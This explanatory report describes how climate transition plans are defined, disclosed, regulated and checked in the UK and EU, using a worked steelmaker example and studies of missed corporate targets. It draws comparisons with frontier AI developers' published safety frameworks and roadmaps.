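# Climate transition plan disclosure as a model for published AI safety plans

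## What is a climate transition plan, and why compare it with an AI safety plan?

A climate transition plan is the part of a company's strategy that sets out its targets and deadlines for moving to a lower-carbon economy, the actions it will take, and the resources it will commit. Companies began publishing these plans in the early 2020s, after hundreds of them had promised to cut their emissions to net zero, many by the middle of the century. Companies that build advanced AI also make long-range promises, to keep much more capable systems safe. Since February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a list of safety goals with dates, which is the closest thing in AI to a transition plan.

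### From a pledge to a plan

The United Nations' *For a livable climate* defines net zero as cutting carbon emissions to a small amount that nature and carbon-removal measures can absorb and durably store. Holding global warming to 1.5°C, the limit governments agreed to aim for in Paris in 2015, would require cutting emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. By June 2024, 107 countries responsible for about 82% of the world's emissions had pledged to reach net zero. The climate plans governments had drawn up by then would together cut emissions by only 2.6% by 2030.

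Companies show a similar gap between targets and plans. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* counted 1,245 companies with net zero targets in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms, up from 417 in 2020. Of these, 860 had a plan to meet their target and 385 had none. Having some plan is also a fairly low bar, since only 7% of companies met all of Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria for a sound target.

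Suppose a cement maker promises net zero by 2050. Most of the managers who made the promise will have retired by then, and for more than two decades nobody can show that they broke it. Now suppose the company also writes that it will cut emissions by 30% from their 2020 level by 2030, that it will convert its largest kiln by 2028, and that the conversion needs a carbon-storage pipeline the government has yet to approve. In climate reporting, the 30% cut is a target, which is a stated result with a deadline and a metric. The kiln conversion is a milestone, a dated intermediate result on the way to the target. The pipeline is a dependency, a condition that must hold for the company to carry out the plan and is often outside its control. In 2028, anyone can check whether the kiln has been converted. If the pipeline is never built, readers will have known for years that the company might cite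 this as its reason for falling short, and will have had time to judge whether the reason is a good one.

### How transition plans arose

The UK government took up the gap between pledges and plans at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. *UK unveils plan for first 'net-zero' financial hub* (2021) reported that Rishi Sunak, then finance minister, told the conference Britain would move towards making firms publish "a clear, deliverable plan", and that environmental campaigners quickly criticised his proposals. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), a coalition of financial firms with $130 trillion in assets, had already called on policymakers to set a date for mandatory plans.

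The UK government's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the announcement described a plan as high-level targets, interim milestones and the steps a company intends to take to meet them. Ministers intended to make publication mandatory but keep the commitment voluntary, so each firm and its shareholders would still choose their own targets. The government did not propose to assess the plans, leaving the market to decide whether they were adequate or credible.

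Nobody had yet agreed what a good plan looked like, so the government also promised a Transition Plan Taskforce (TPT) to write a "gold standard". The Treasury formally launched it on 25 April 2022, according to *HM Treasury launches UK Transition Plan Taskforce* (2022) by the UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment, which helped to run the taskforce's secretariat. The taskforce itself gives the date as March. A Treasury minister and the chief executive of the insurer Aviva chaired it, and more than 100 organisations from finance, business, government, universities and civil society contributed. The government had asked it to report by the end of 2022, but the finished *Disclosure Framework* (2023) came out in October 2023.

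The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) had already issued IFRS S2, its international standard for climate disclosure, in June 2023. The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, which also oversees the accounting standards that listed companies use in much of the world. The TPT adopted the ISSB's definition of a transition plan and wrote its framework as more detailed guidance for companies reporting under IFRS S2.

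The two efforts then formally merged. In June 2024 the IFRS Foundation announced in *ISSB delivers further harmonisation of the sustainability disclosure landscape* (2024) that it would take over the TPT's disclosure material. It wanted to reduce the number of overlapping frameworks, several of which it had already absorbed when it created the ISSB. The TPT wound up on 31 October 2024, as the law firm Linklaters recorded in *UK: Transition Plan Taskforce concluded its work and published final report*. In June 2025 the foundation published *Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition* (2025), guidance that builds on the TPT's material but does not change the requirements of IFRS S2.

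The material's purpose changed when the TPT handed it to the IFRS Foundation. The TPT had tried to set out what a good plan contains. The IFRS Foundation wants investors to receive a useful account of whatever plan a company has, and it said in 2024 that it would not require companies to do any transition planning. Anyone writing a standard for AI safety plans would face the same early choice between requiring a good plan and requiring an honest description of the existing one.

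### Planning, plan and disclosure

The ISSB defines a transition plan in IFRS S2 as "an aspect of an entity's overall strategy" that sets out its "targets, actions or resources for its transition towards a lower-carbon economy". These actions include cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Read literally, the "or" would let a strategy with only a target count as a plan, whereas the UK government in 2021 had asked for targets, milestones and steps together. The TPT kept the ISSB's wording but added many recommendations.

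The IFRS Foundation's guidance distinguishes three things that people loosely call a "transition plan". Transition planning is the process by which a company sets its goals and works out what to do about them. The transition plan is the outcome of that process, and a company may write it only for its own managers. Disclosure is what the company tells outsiders about the plan. IFRS S2 governs only disclosure. It does not require a company to have a transition plan or to publish the one it has, but it does require a company with a plan to give investors information about it, including its key assumptions and dependencies.

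At the cement maker, planning might involve a year of engineering studies, the plan might be a long document for the board, and the disclosure might be a few pages in the annual report. The disclosure can make a weak plan look better than it is, or a strong one look worse if the company's lawyers are nervous about publishing forecasts. Similarly, an AI developer presumably has internal plans for its safety research, with staff and computing time assigned to them, and outsiders see only the part it decides to publish.

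### What AI developers publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In their analysis of SB 53, California's AI transparency bill, State Assembly staff distinguished these companies by the extraordinary amount of computing power they use. Frontier developers publish several kinds of safety document.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what protections each one calls for. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The law also requires transparency reports (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

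A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It typically describes the safety tests the developer ran, the results, and the protections it put in place before release.

A safety roadmap is a developer's published list of safety goals, sometimes with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers areas including safeguards (preventing dangerous use of its models), alignment (making sure the models do not cause harm on their own) and policy. Anthropic published it partly for internal reasons. Many of the goals require departments with separate reporting lines to work together, and the company hopes that a public commitment will act as a "forcing function" on those departments.

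The statements in these documents differ in how soon an outsider could show them to be false. A system card mostly states which tests a model went through and which protections it has now. Someone with enough access could check these claims the day the card appears. In climate terms, it resembles a company's emissions figure for last year.

Safety frameworks rely on conditional statements, which describe what a developer will do if a model turns out to have some dangerous capability. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the interim if it could not put the required protections in place immediately. A precondition, meaning a safety condition that a developer says must be met before it takes a step such as training or releasing a model, is also a conditional statement. Unlike a dependency in a climate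 plan, which is something the company is waiting for, a precondition is a restriction the developer places on itself. Conditional promises suit AI safety because nobody knows when a capability will arrive. Their drawback is that outsiders cannot test them until the condition comes true, and the developer usually decides whether it has.

Dated statements commit a developer to finishing a piece of safety work by a given day, so it can publicly miss a deadline even if nothing dangerous has happened. The goals may be modest. When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 2 April 2026, it reported launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders could reasonably ask whether and when those things happened. It is harder to judge whether they made any model safer, and a date does not help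 with that. A developer that wants a clean record can also choose easy goals, much as the cement maker can promise to replace a kiln that it was going to replace anyway.

### Why compare them

A company that promises net zero by 2050 and an AI developer that promises to keep its future models safe are both asking for trust now based on what they will do later. Keeping the promise costs money in the meantime. A cement maker has to rebuild kilns that are still profitable, and an AI developer has to give staff and computing power to safety work, and perhaps hold back a model while a competitor releases one. Outsiders can't easily judge either company, because the engineering studies and safety tests are kept inside it. This makes it easy for a company to make the promise and then tempting to put off the work.

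The TPT used the term "greenwishing" for relying too heavily on optimistic long-term assumptions, such as the arrival of a new technology, and neglecting action in the short term. A developer that trains ever more capable models on the expectation that safety research will catch up is open to a similar criticism. The TPT advised companies to state their assumptions and the outside factors they depend on, so that readers can see how much of the plan depends on hope. It seems an AI developer could follow this advice even before there is agreement on what "safe" means.

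The comparison is imperfect. Safety has no unit equivalent to tonnes of emissions. Climate targets also run over decades, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.1 in April 2026 to version 3.4 in July. A five-year milestone is ordinary for a cement kiln but might mean very little for an AI laboratory. Finally, the UK could leave the market to judge climate plans because investors were already asking for them. It is much less clear who would judge a safety plan, or whether an AI company's investors are the right people to do it.

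Companies have several years of experience with climate reporting, and some have published plans and then changed their minds. This experience raises two questions for AI. Should frontier developers publish dated plans for their safety work, with milestones and preconditions? If they did, who outside the company could check whether they had kept to them?

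## What must a transition plan disclose, and which companies must publish one?

The Transition Plan Taskforce's framework and the ISSB's standard, IFRS S2, require much of the same information. Under either one, a company must disclose what it measures, its baseline, its targets and their deadlines, the assumptions its plan depends on, and its progress so far. Companies can choose whether to follow the Taskforce's framework, but a government or regulator can make IFRS S2 a legal requirement.

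### The Taskforce's framework

The TPT organised its framework around three principles. Ambition means a plan should reflect the urgency of climate change and respond to governments' commitments. Action means turning long-term goals into concrete steps, especially in the short term, and giving those steps enough money and staff. Accountability means making particular people responsible for the plan and reporting on progress every year.

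The TPT's guidance on ambition warned companies against looking only at their own emissions. A company that sells a coal mine can report lower emissions even if the new owner keeps digging coal, perhaps for longer than the seller would have. The TPT called this "paper decarbonisation". It wanted companies to cut their own emissions, plan for the risks and opportunities of climate change, and help the wider economy change. Any published target has the same weakness, because a company can usually reach the number without serving the target's purpose.

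The TPT set out five elements below the principles and divided them into 19 sub-elements. Foundations (three sub-elements) covers the plan's overall aim and the assumptions behind it. Implementation strategy (four) covers what the company will do and how it will pay for it, and engagement strategy (three) covers its dealings with suppliers, its industry and government. Metrics and targets has four sub-elements, and governance has five, ranging from board oversight to executive pay. The TPT used "shall" for items it thought relevant to every good plan, so long as they matter to investors, and "may" for optional ones.

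Sub-element 1.3 covers key assumptions and external factors. A company should state what it assumes and depends on, when it expects each thing to happen, and how each affects the plan's chances of success. The TPT's examples include government policy, the cost of borrowing, new technology, customer demand and the physical effects of warming. The company should also disclose whether its financial statements reflect the same assumptions, which is a good test of its sincerity. For example, an oil company might say in its plan that demand for oil will soon fall, while valuing its oil fields in its accounts as if demand will hold up.

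The TPT hoped that openness about assumptions would help counter both greenwashing and greenwishing. It defines greenwashing as making climate or environmental claims that a company cannot substantiate, which may mislead consumers and others. A cement maker that advertises "green cement" without evidence is greenwashing. If it leaves its kilns unchanged because it expects cheap carbon capture in the 2040s, it is greenwishing, and it may sincerely believe its plan. But disclosing that assumption doesn't make it more likely to come true, and a company can fully comply with the framework while publishing a wildly optimistic one.

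The implementation element is meant to connect the targets to action. A company should list current and planned actions for its operations and products, with timelines, including changes to equipment and the retirement of high-emission plant. It should also state how much it expects these actions to contribute to the plan's aim. For example, a reader can follow up on "we will replace the burners at two plants by 2027, which should provide about a tenth of the planned cut", but "we will improve energy efficiency" would be too vague.

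Sub-element 2.4 says that a company should explain how it is resourcing the plan and how it expects the plan to affect its finances over the short, medium and long term. This includes investments it intends to make but has not yet signed contracts for. The TPT allowed a company to leave out figures for the financial effects if it could not separate them from other effects, if the estimates would be too uncertain to be useful, or if it lacked the skills to produce them. A company that uses this exemption has to explain why and describe how the plan fits into its investment decisions. The exemption is wide, but it does not cover the explanation of how the company is resourcing the plan.

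The fourth element, metrics and targets, covers emissions, finance, the use of carbon credits (tradable units that represent emissions cut or removed elsewhere), and the company's operations and governance. For each target, the TPT recommended disclosing nearly the same details as IFRS S2, plus the starting value as well as the starting year and, where possible, the path the company expects to follow to the target. At least once a year, the company should report its performance against each target, any trends, and how far its measurements rely on estimates, and explain any revisions.

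The annual update belongs in the company's financial report. The TPT also recommended publishing the whole plan as a standalone document, and updating it whenever it changes significantly or at least every three years. It advised companies to define "short-term" as no more than three years, to match this cycle. A company that follows both recommendations will publish its next full plan at about the time its short-term promises fall due. The TPT accepted that a separate document means extra work and some duplication, but thought outsiders would find it easier to compare plans and hold companies to account.

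### What IFRS S2 requires

A company with no transition plan may still have to make disclosures under IFRS S2, because paragraph 33 applies to every climate target a company has set or that law or regulation requires it to meet. The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about an entity’s climate-related transition, including information about transition plans* (2025) explains that a company with a climate goal but no formal plan must disclose how it is pursuing the goal, for instance by changing its products or equipment. A company with a formal plan must give the same explanation and also disclose the plan's existence, key assumptions and dependencies. If it has published the plan, it can refer readers to a precise part of that document, provided the document is available at the same time and on the same terms as the rest of its climate disclosures.

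Paragraph 14(a)(iv) requires a company to disclose its plan's assumptions and dependencies. The IFRS Foundation's examples of dependencies include a technology for removing emissions, a sufficient water supply, and the ability of the company's own workers to make the necessary changes, so a dependency can be internal to the company. An assumption is something the company took to be true about the future when it drew up the plan. The two often overlap. For example, a company that needs a new power line depends on the line and also assumes it will be ready by a certain date.

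Paragraph 14(c) requires a company to report, in both numbers and words, on the progress of plans it disclosed in earlier years. A company that announced a large project in one report cannot omit it from the next because it went badly, at least while the project still matters to investors. Without such a rule, readers would have to check old reports to find out what had been dropped.

For each target, paragraph 33 requires the company to disclose the metric, the objective, the part of the company covered, the period, the base period for measuring progress, and any milestones. The company must also explain how the latest international climate agreement informed the target and, if the target is a number, state whether it is absolute or an intensity target. An absolute target limits total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of something, such as a tonne of steel, so total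 emissions can rise if the company makes more steel.

Paragraph 34 requires a company to disclose whether a third party has validated the target and the method for setting it, how the company reviews the target, which metrics it uses to monitor progress, and any revisions, with an explanation. The paragraph does not require validation, and it allows a company to weaken a target as long as the company discloses and explains the change. Paragraph 35 requires the company to report its performance against each target and analyse any trends or changes.

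These requirements cover only material information. Under the ISSB's standards, information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" by investors, lenders and other creditors. If a company's plan would close the main employer in a small town, the company would have to disclose the effect on the town only so far as it might affect the company's own prospects, for example through strikes or a refused permit. When the IFRS Foundation took over the TPT's material, it adjusted the parts meant for a wider readership, as well as advice on running a business and references to UK policy. Governments can still add their own requirements for other readers.

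Materiality in this sense would probably be a poor test for AI safety plans. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but a serious accident with an advanced AI system could cost the public far more than the developer is worth. Investors therefore have less reason than the public to ask about unlikely disasters. A standard for AI developers could borrow the details in paragraphs 33 to 35, but it would probably need a different rule for what developers may leave out.

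### A steelmaker's target, filled in

The example of a hypothetical steelmaker shows how these paragraphs fit together. Its plants directly emitted 2.0 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, and it promises to cut this by 30%, to 1.4 million tonnes, by 2030. If emissions fall by the same amount each year, the cut is 0.12 million tonnes a year. The company's 2027 milestone of 1.76 million tonnes matches that pace.

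Most of the early emissions cuts should come from an electric furnace that replaces part of the steelmaker's coal-based production and saves 0.19 million tonnes in a full year. The furnace needs a new grid connection, which the network operator has promised for mid-August 2026. It would then run for about four and a half months that year and save 0.07 million tonnes. Smaller efficiency measures should save another 0.05 million, which would bring 2026 emissions down to 1.88 million tonnes.

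The company first discloses the plan in its annual report for 2025. A year later it has to report that the connection is late and that it emitted 1.95 million tonnes in 2026. Its second report might contain the following entries.

| Paragraph of IFRS S2 | Required information | The steelmaker's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14(a)(iv) | Key assumptions | Electricity stays cheap enough to run the furnace at full output, and there is enough scrap steel to feed it |
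| 14(a)(iv) | Dependencies | A grid connection, which the network operator first promised for August 2026 and now promises for August 2027 |
| 14(c) | Progress of plans disclosed earlier | Efficiency measures finished; furnace built but standing idle without power |
| 33(a) | Metric | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year |
| 33(b) | Objective | Mitigation (reducing the company's emissions) |
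| 33(c) | Part of the company covered | All its steelworks |
| 33(d) | Period | 2026 to 2030 |
| 33(e) | Base period | 2025, when emissions were 2.0 million tonnes |
| 33(f) | Milestones | 1.76 million tonnes, originally for 2027 and now for 2028 |
| 33(g) | Absolute or intensity | Absolute |
| 33(h) | Influence of the latest climate agreement | The company considered its government's pledge under the Paris Agreement, but does not claim that the target is consistent with 1.5°C |
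| 34(a) | Third-party validation | None |
| 34(b) | Review process | The board reviews the target every February |
| 34(c) | Monitoring metrics | Direct emissions, and the share of steel that comes from the electric furnace |
| 34(d) | Revisions and reasons | Milestone moved by one year because of the late grid connection |
| 35 | Performance and trends | 1.95 million tonnes in 2026, a cut of 0.05 million against 0.12 million on a straight line |

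Some entries that look minor, such as the type of target, matter a great deal. If the steelmaker had chosen an intensity target, falling from 2.0 to 1.4 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, a straight-line path would require 1.88 tonnes in 2026. Suppose it made 1.0 million tonnes of steel in 2025 and 1.04 million in 2026. Its 1.95 million tonnes of emissions in 2026 would equal 1.875 tonnes per tonne of steel, so it could report that it was on track. A company that has fallen behind on one type of target can therefore switch to the other and report that it is on track, without doing anything differently.

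The target also covers only direct emissions, which climate accountants call Scope 1. Emissions from generating the electricity a company buys are Scope 2, and emissions elsewhere in its value chain, from suppliers to customers who use its products, are Scope 3. An electric furnace burns less coal at the steelworks, but if its power comes from an outside gas plant, some of the emissions move from Scope 1 to Scope 2, which this target doesn't count. Paragraph 36 of IFRS S2 therefore requires a company to state which scopes an emissions target covers, and paragraph 29 requires it to report all three totals, subject to materiality.

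A straight line may also be the wrong basis for judging progress, because steelworks tend to cut emissions in large steps as one furnace replaces another. The IFRS Foundation suggests that a company disclose whether it expects steady progress, an S-shaped curve or sudden changes. If a steelmaker had announced in advance that it expected almost no cut in 2026 and a sharp one in 2027, it could fairly describe 1.95 million tonnes as on schedule. The same explanation would be much less convincing if the company first gave it after the result.

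The steelmaker also has to explain its new milestone. It could write that it had "updated its pathway to reflect external conditions", which would tell readers almost nothing. A proper revision notice would look more like this:

> In last year's report, the company set a milestone of 1.76 million tonnes of direct emissions for 2027. It now expects to emit 1.88 million tonnes that year and has moved the milestone to 2028, because the electric furnace's grid connection, which it listed as a dependency last year, is delayed. The company applied for the connection in March 2023, and in June 2026 the network operator moved the date from August 2026 to August 2027. The efficiency measures saved 0.05 million tonnes, as planned. The 2030 target is still 1.4 million tonnes. To reach it, the company will have to cut emissions by 0.18 million tonnes a year in 2029 and 2030, instead of 0.12 million.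 It plans to do this by converting a second furnace in early 2029, a year earlier than planned, and has added the cost to its investment budget. The base year, the metric and the works covered have not changed. The board approved this revision in February 2027.

A reader can check most of this against the previous year's report. The dates also help show who was at fault, since a company that applied for its connection only in 2025 could hardly blame the network operator alone. Perhaps the most useful figure is the new rate of 0.18 million tonnes a year. Each time a company postpones a milestone but keeps its final target, it has to cut emissions faster in the remaining years. A company could keep doing this until 2029 and still claim to be committed to its 2030 target, which is greenwishing. Readers will spot this sooner if the company has to publish the rate it now needs. Under IFRS S2,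 a company has to disclose only the revision and an explanation, so one that wanted to be vague could probably leave out much of the detail in this notice.

### Which UK companies must publish a plan

IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government, regulator or stock exchange has adopted it. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Corporate Reporting Consultation Signals Future Sustainability Reporting Direction* (2026), the IFRS Foundation counted 37 jurisdictions that, on 1 October 2026, were using the ISSB's standards or taking steps to adopt them. In February 2026, the UK published its own version, UK SRS S2, with limited changes, but companies do not have to use it unless it is written into company law or the rules for listed companies. Linklaters explains that both already contain climate disclosure rules based on earlier international recommendations from the Task Force on Climate-related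 Financial Disclosures (TCFD).

The UK government's promise of mandatory transition plans has changed several times since 2021. By 2023, the TPT recorded, the government had committed only to consult on making the largest companies disclose their plans "if they have them". The government elected in 2024 had made a much stronger commitment in its manifesto, which it restated in a consultation that opened on 25 June 2025, according to Linklaters. It committed to making UK-regulated financial institutions and companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange, "develop and implement credible transition plans" in line with 1.5°C. Unlike a duty to disclose, a duty to implement could be breached by a company that failed to do what its plan promised.

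The consultation closed in September 2025. In June 2026 the energy department still had not responded, although a minister's written answer in Parliament, *Climate Change* (White, 2026), promised a response "shortly". In September the government opened a much broader consultation on company reporting. Slaughter and May's *Modernising Corporate Reporting* (2026) found that the new consultation did not deal with transition plans in any depth and left them to future announcements. It was due to close on 30 November, with an outcome by the end of May 2027. A separate review of the existing climate rules in company law is due by spring 2027. On 5 November 2026, BusinessGreen's *Now is the time to deliver* (2026) reported that the prime minister was facing calls to honour the promise made at COP26 five years earlier.

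The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, softened its proposed climate reporting rules after consulting on them. In January 2026 it proposed to make reporting under UK SRS S2 mandatory for listed companies, except for Scope 3 emissions, according to Slaughter and May's summary. The final rules, published on 30 September in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), put the whole standard on a "comply or explain" basis. A company that omits something must identify the omission, give its reasons and describe any steps it is taking to provide the information later. Cyprus Mail's *Britain’s financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026) reported the FCA's explanation that respondents had questioned whether a mandatory standard would be proportionate and good for the UK's competitiveness.

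The FCA kept a requirement on transition plans. National Law Review's *UK Replaces TCFD Climate Disclosure Rules with Broader Sustainability Reporting* explains that companies in certain listing categories must state whether they have published a transition plan and where readers can find it, or explain why they have not published one. The rules do not require companies to prepare a plan or obtain assurance, but companies must disclose whether they have obtained assurance. The rules apply to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, so the first reports should appear in 2028. The legal text, the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026), takes its definition of a transition plan from UK SRS S2 and cites the IFRS Foundation's 2025 guidance. Some of the TPT's work has entered UK regulation through that guidance.

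It is debatable how much the FCA's retreat matters. Its review of FTSE 350 companies' 2025 annual reports found that 92% complied with the TCFD's recommendations, as Cyprus Mail also reported, under rules that were also "comply or explain". Large listed companies may well keep complying without being forced to. But the 92% figure doesn't measure how informative the reports were, and it covers a narrower set of recommendations than the new standard. The new rules also let a company not publish a transition plan if it explains why. They don't apply to private companies, or to foreign companies that merely do business in the UK.

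### What remains of the EU's duties

The EU had gone further than the UK towards making plans compulsory. Its climate reporting standard, ESRS E1, requires the companies it covers to disclose their transition plans or, if they have none, to state whether and when they will adopt one. The FCA's new rule is similar, but it requires a company without a plan to explain why it has none. A separate EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, went beyond disclosure and would have required very large companies to adopt a transition plan and carry it out.

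The EU cut back both laws in its "Omnibus" package, which negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on in December 2025. The package limits sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, so the disclosure duty in ESRS E1 applies to far fewer companies than the EU first intended. The EU has also been simplifying the reporting standards. The negotiators removed the duty to adopt and carry out a transition plan from the due diligence directive before any company had to comply with it.

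## Who checks climate transition plans, and do companies keep to them?

Since the EU dropped its planned requirement for companies to carry out their transition plans, a company in the UK or the EU can usually miss its climate targets without breaking any law. WWF-UK's *Disclose to Decarbonise* (2024) explains that, under British law, directors must compensate their company for losses caused by statements in certain annual reports that they knew to be untrue or made recklessly. But directors who set a target in good faith and then miss it are probably not liable. Most of the pressure to keep to a plan therefore has to come from outsiders, such as assurers, target validators, investors and journalists.

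### What an assurer can confirm

Assurance is an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on whether readers can rely on reported information. Audit firms offer it at two levels. Audits of company accounts provide reasonable assurance, which means the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair and follow the rules. Limited assurance takes less work and costs less, and the practitioner states only that they found nothing to suggest the information is materially wrong. According to WWF-UK, most sustainability reporting worldwide gets limited assurance or a narrower check.

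The hypothetical steelmaker reported emissions of 1.95 million tonnes for 2026. To give reasonable assurance on that figure, a practitioner might visit the works, test the meters, match coal purchases to invoices and recalculate the total. For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the staff who compiled the figure, compare it with the previous year's and follow up on anything odd. Either check could catch a furnace the company had left out, but the limited one is more likely to miss it.

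The steelmaker's 2030 target is harder to assure because its 2030 emissions can't be measured yet. A practitioner can check the 2025 baseline, the arithmetic, and whether the network operator promised a grid connection for August 2027, but can't confirm that the company will emit only 1.4 million tonnes in 2030. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a general standard for this kind of work, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It covers forecasts as well as past figures, but a practitioner who signs off a forecast is commenting on how the company prepared it, not promising that it will come true.

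WWF-UK argues that audit firms don't assess whether a plan is good enough for the climate and likely to work, which it considers the more important question. Both levels of assurance mainly cover process, so a company could get a clean report for accurately describing an inadequate plan. WWF-UK wants the government to develop a separate group of organisations to judge the quality of the plans. It also wants assurance to become compulsory in stages, with reasonable assurance required sooner for past figures than for forecasts.

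Readers also need to know what level of assurance a report received. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed companies that had voluntarily paid for assurance of their energy and carbon reports. WWF-UK notes that only 70% adequately explained the level of assurance. The others said little more than that someone had "audited" or "verified" the numbers.

### Target validation, investor scores and shareholder votes

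The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit organisation, checks whether a company's emissions target is ambitious enough to fit the world's climate goals. It would probably send back the steelmaker's target because that target leaves out emissions from purchased electricity. This check is useful because few investors could work out for themselves how fast a steelmaker should cut its emissions. But the SBTi approves a target at the start, when the company has done little beyond setting it.

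Some critics doubt that validation reliably tests even how ambitious a target is. The NewClimate Institute, a research organisation that assesses companies' climate pledges, argues that companies with validated targets can still be off a 1.5°C pathway. It also complains that the current system rewards companies for ambitious-sounding targets, largely regardless of whether they meet them.

Investors have set up their own scoring schemes. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses the world's largest corporate emitters to cut emissions, scores those companies against a common benchmark. The Transition Pathway Initiative, whose research centre is at the London School of Economics, scores how well companies manage climate risk and separately compares their emissions with a pathway for their industry. Non-profit groups publish scores too. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2021–2024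 in review* covers 450 companies in high-emitting sectors.

Scores make it much easier to compare companies, and a scorer who returns each year can notice when a company has weakened a target. But scorers work mostly from what companies publish. A steelmaker that doesn't disclose a late grid connection could keep a good score until the delay showed up in its emissions figures. A low score also has no effect unless investors act on it, for example by selling shares or voting against directors.

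Some companies put their climate plan to a shareholder vote. These votes are usually advisory, so the board can lawfully ignore the result. Shareholders may also approve a weak plan because it is cheap, and the board can change the plan the following year without holding another vote.

### What happened to 1,041 targets for 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of a working paper by Lu, Kim and Jiang, covers 1,041 companies that had set an emissions target ending in 2020. *Nature Climate Change* published the finished study in January 2025. The data come from companies' reports to CDP, a non-profit that runs a large yearly questionnaire on companies' environmental record. Lu, Kim and Jiang found that 633 companies had met their target and 88 had missed it. The other 320, or 31%, reported no outcome, and the paper calls them "disappeared" firms.

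In 2017, the airline Finnair announced that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. By then Finnair had new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Outsiders can find such cases by reading old reports, but the authors cannot publish a list because their data agreement with CDP bars them from naming companies.

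Companies that were doing badly seem to have been less likely to report the outcome. Researchers used emissions data to check 117 disappeared firms that had promised to cut their total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed the target, Columbia News Service reports. Among the companies that did report an outcome, only 12% had missed. If the 63% rate held for all 320 disappeared firms, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, would have missed their targets. This estimate is rough because many of the other disappeared firms probably had intensity targets, which a growing company may find easier to meet.

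Few of the 88 companies that missed their target drew attention to the failure. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of those 78 companies, 26 acknowledged in the report that they had not fully met the target, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure. Lu and colleagues also searched two news databases and found coverage of only three of the 88 companies, all of which had already admitted the failure in their own reports. They found no coverage of disappeared targets.

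The authors found no significant change in the companies' share prices or trading volumes when the outcomes came out. Media sentiment and environmental ratings did not get significantly worse, and the number of shareholder proposals did not rise significantly. Yet companies that announced new targets got widespread coverage, and rating agencies treated the announcements as good news. Companies apparently benefited from announcing a target and faced no significant penalty for missing it.

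The three companies that got press coverage were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* reports that the shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market after the articles appeared, and that both companies later received shareholder proposals on the environment. The same article swaps the number of companies that met and missed their targets, which makes success look rare. Two companies are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, companies suffer for being honest. Lu told Trellis that the silence also wastes information, because a company that missed its target due to poor government support could explain this and others could learn from it.

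Most of the 1,041 companies in this study met their target, even on the rougher estimate. But the companies chose their own targets, and some may have been easy to meet. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, which must have helped some companies meet theirs. The study also can't show that the targets caused any of the cuts. Aldy, Toffel and Ong reviewed research on voluntary climate commitments and found that companies' targets often mirror goals that governments have already set. A company with such a target might have cut its emissions by the same amount without it.

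The finding of no market reaction is also weaker than it sounds, because a small average penalty would be hard to detect with only 88 failures. Almost nobody heard about those failures, so the study doesn't show how investors would react to a widely known one.

### How many plans are credible?

Most of the targets for 2020 predate formal transition plans. There are good counts of what companies disclose about these plans, but much less evidence of what they do. CDP's *Climate Transition Plans* found that 32% of the companies reporting to CDP in 2025 had a plan, and that fewer than 1% of those plans were credible.

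CDP judges the credibility of a company's plan by its answers on 23 indicators, which cover areas such as governance, targets, financial planning and dealings with suppliers. In 2025 only 15% of companies gave adequate information on 16 or more of them. Japan had the most organisations that covered all 23, with 17. Financial planning used to be one of the weakest areas and is still weak, although the share of companies with credible disclosure on it rose from 5% in 2023 to 17% in 2025.

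An earlier count gave a similar result. Reuters' *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP* reported that 81 of 18,600 companies (0.4%) had disclosed information on all 21 indicators that CDP used at the time. The indicators have changed since, so the two counts don't show a precise trend.

CDP's test is demanding, and a company with a serious plan could fail it by leaving a few questions unanswered. Because it tests disclosure, a company could also answer every question well, do nothing, and keep its score until its later answers revealed the inaction.

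CDP did follow up on companies that said in 2023 that they would write a transition plan within two years. Of those that kept reporting to CDP, 41% had written one by the 2025 count, and 52% said they were on track to finish by the end of that year. These figures leave out companies that stopped reporting, and the study of 2020 targets suggests that those companies are the bigger concern.

The consultancy EY's *Global Climate Action Barometer 2025* (2025) found that 64% of the companies it studied had a transition plan, but that most of these had made no progress on earlier commitments about their plans or were moving backwards. The 64% figure is twice CDP's, probably because EY studied a different set of companies.

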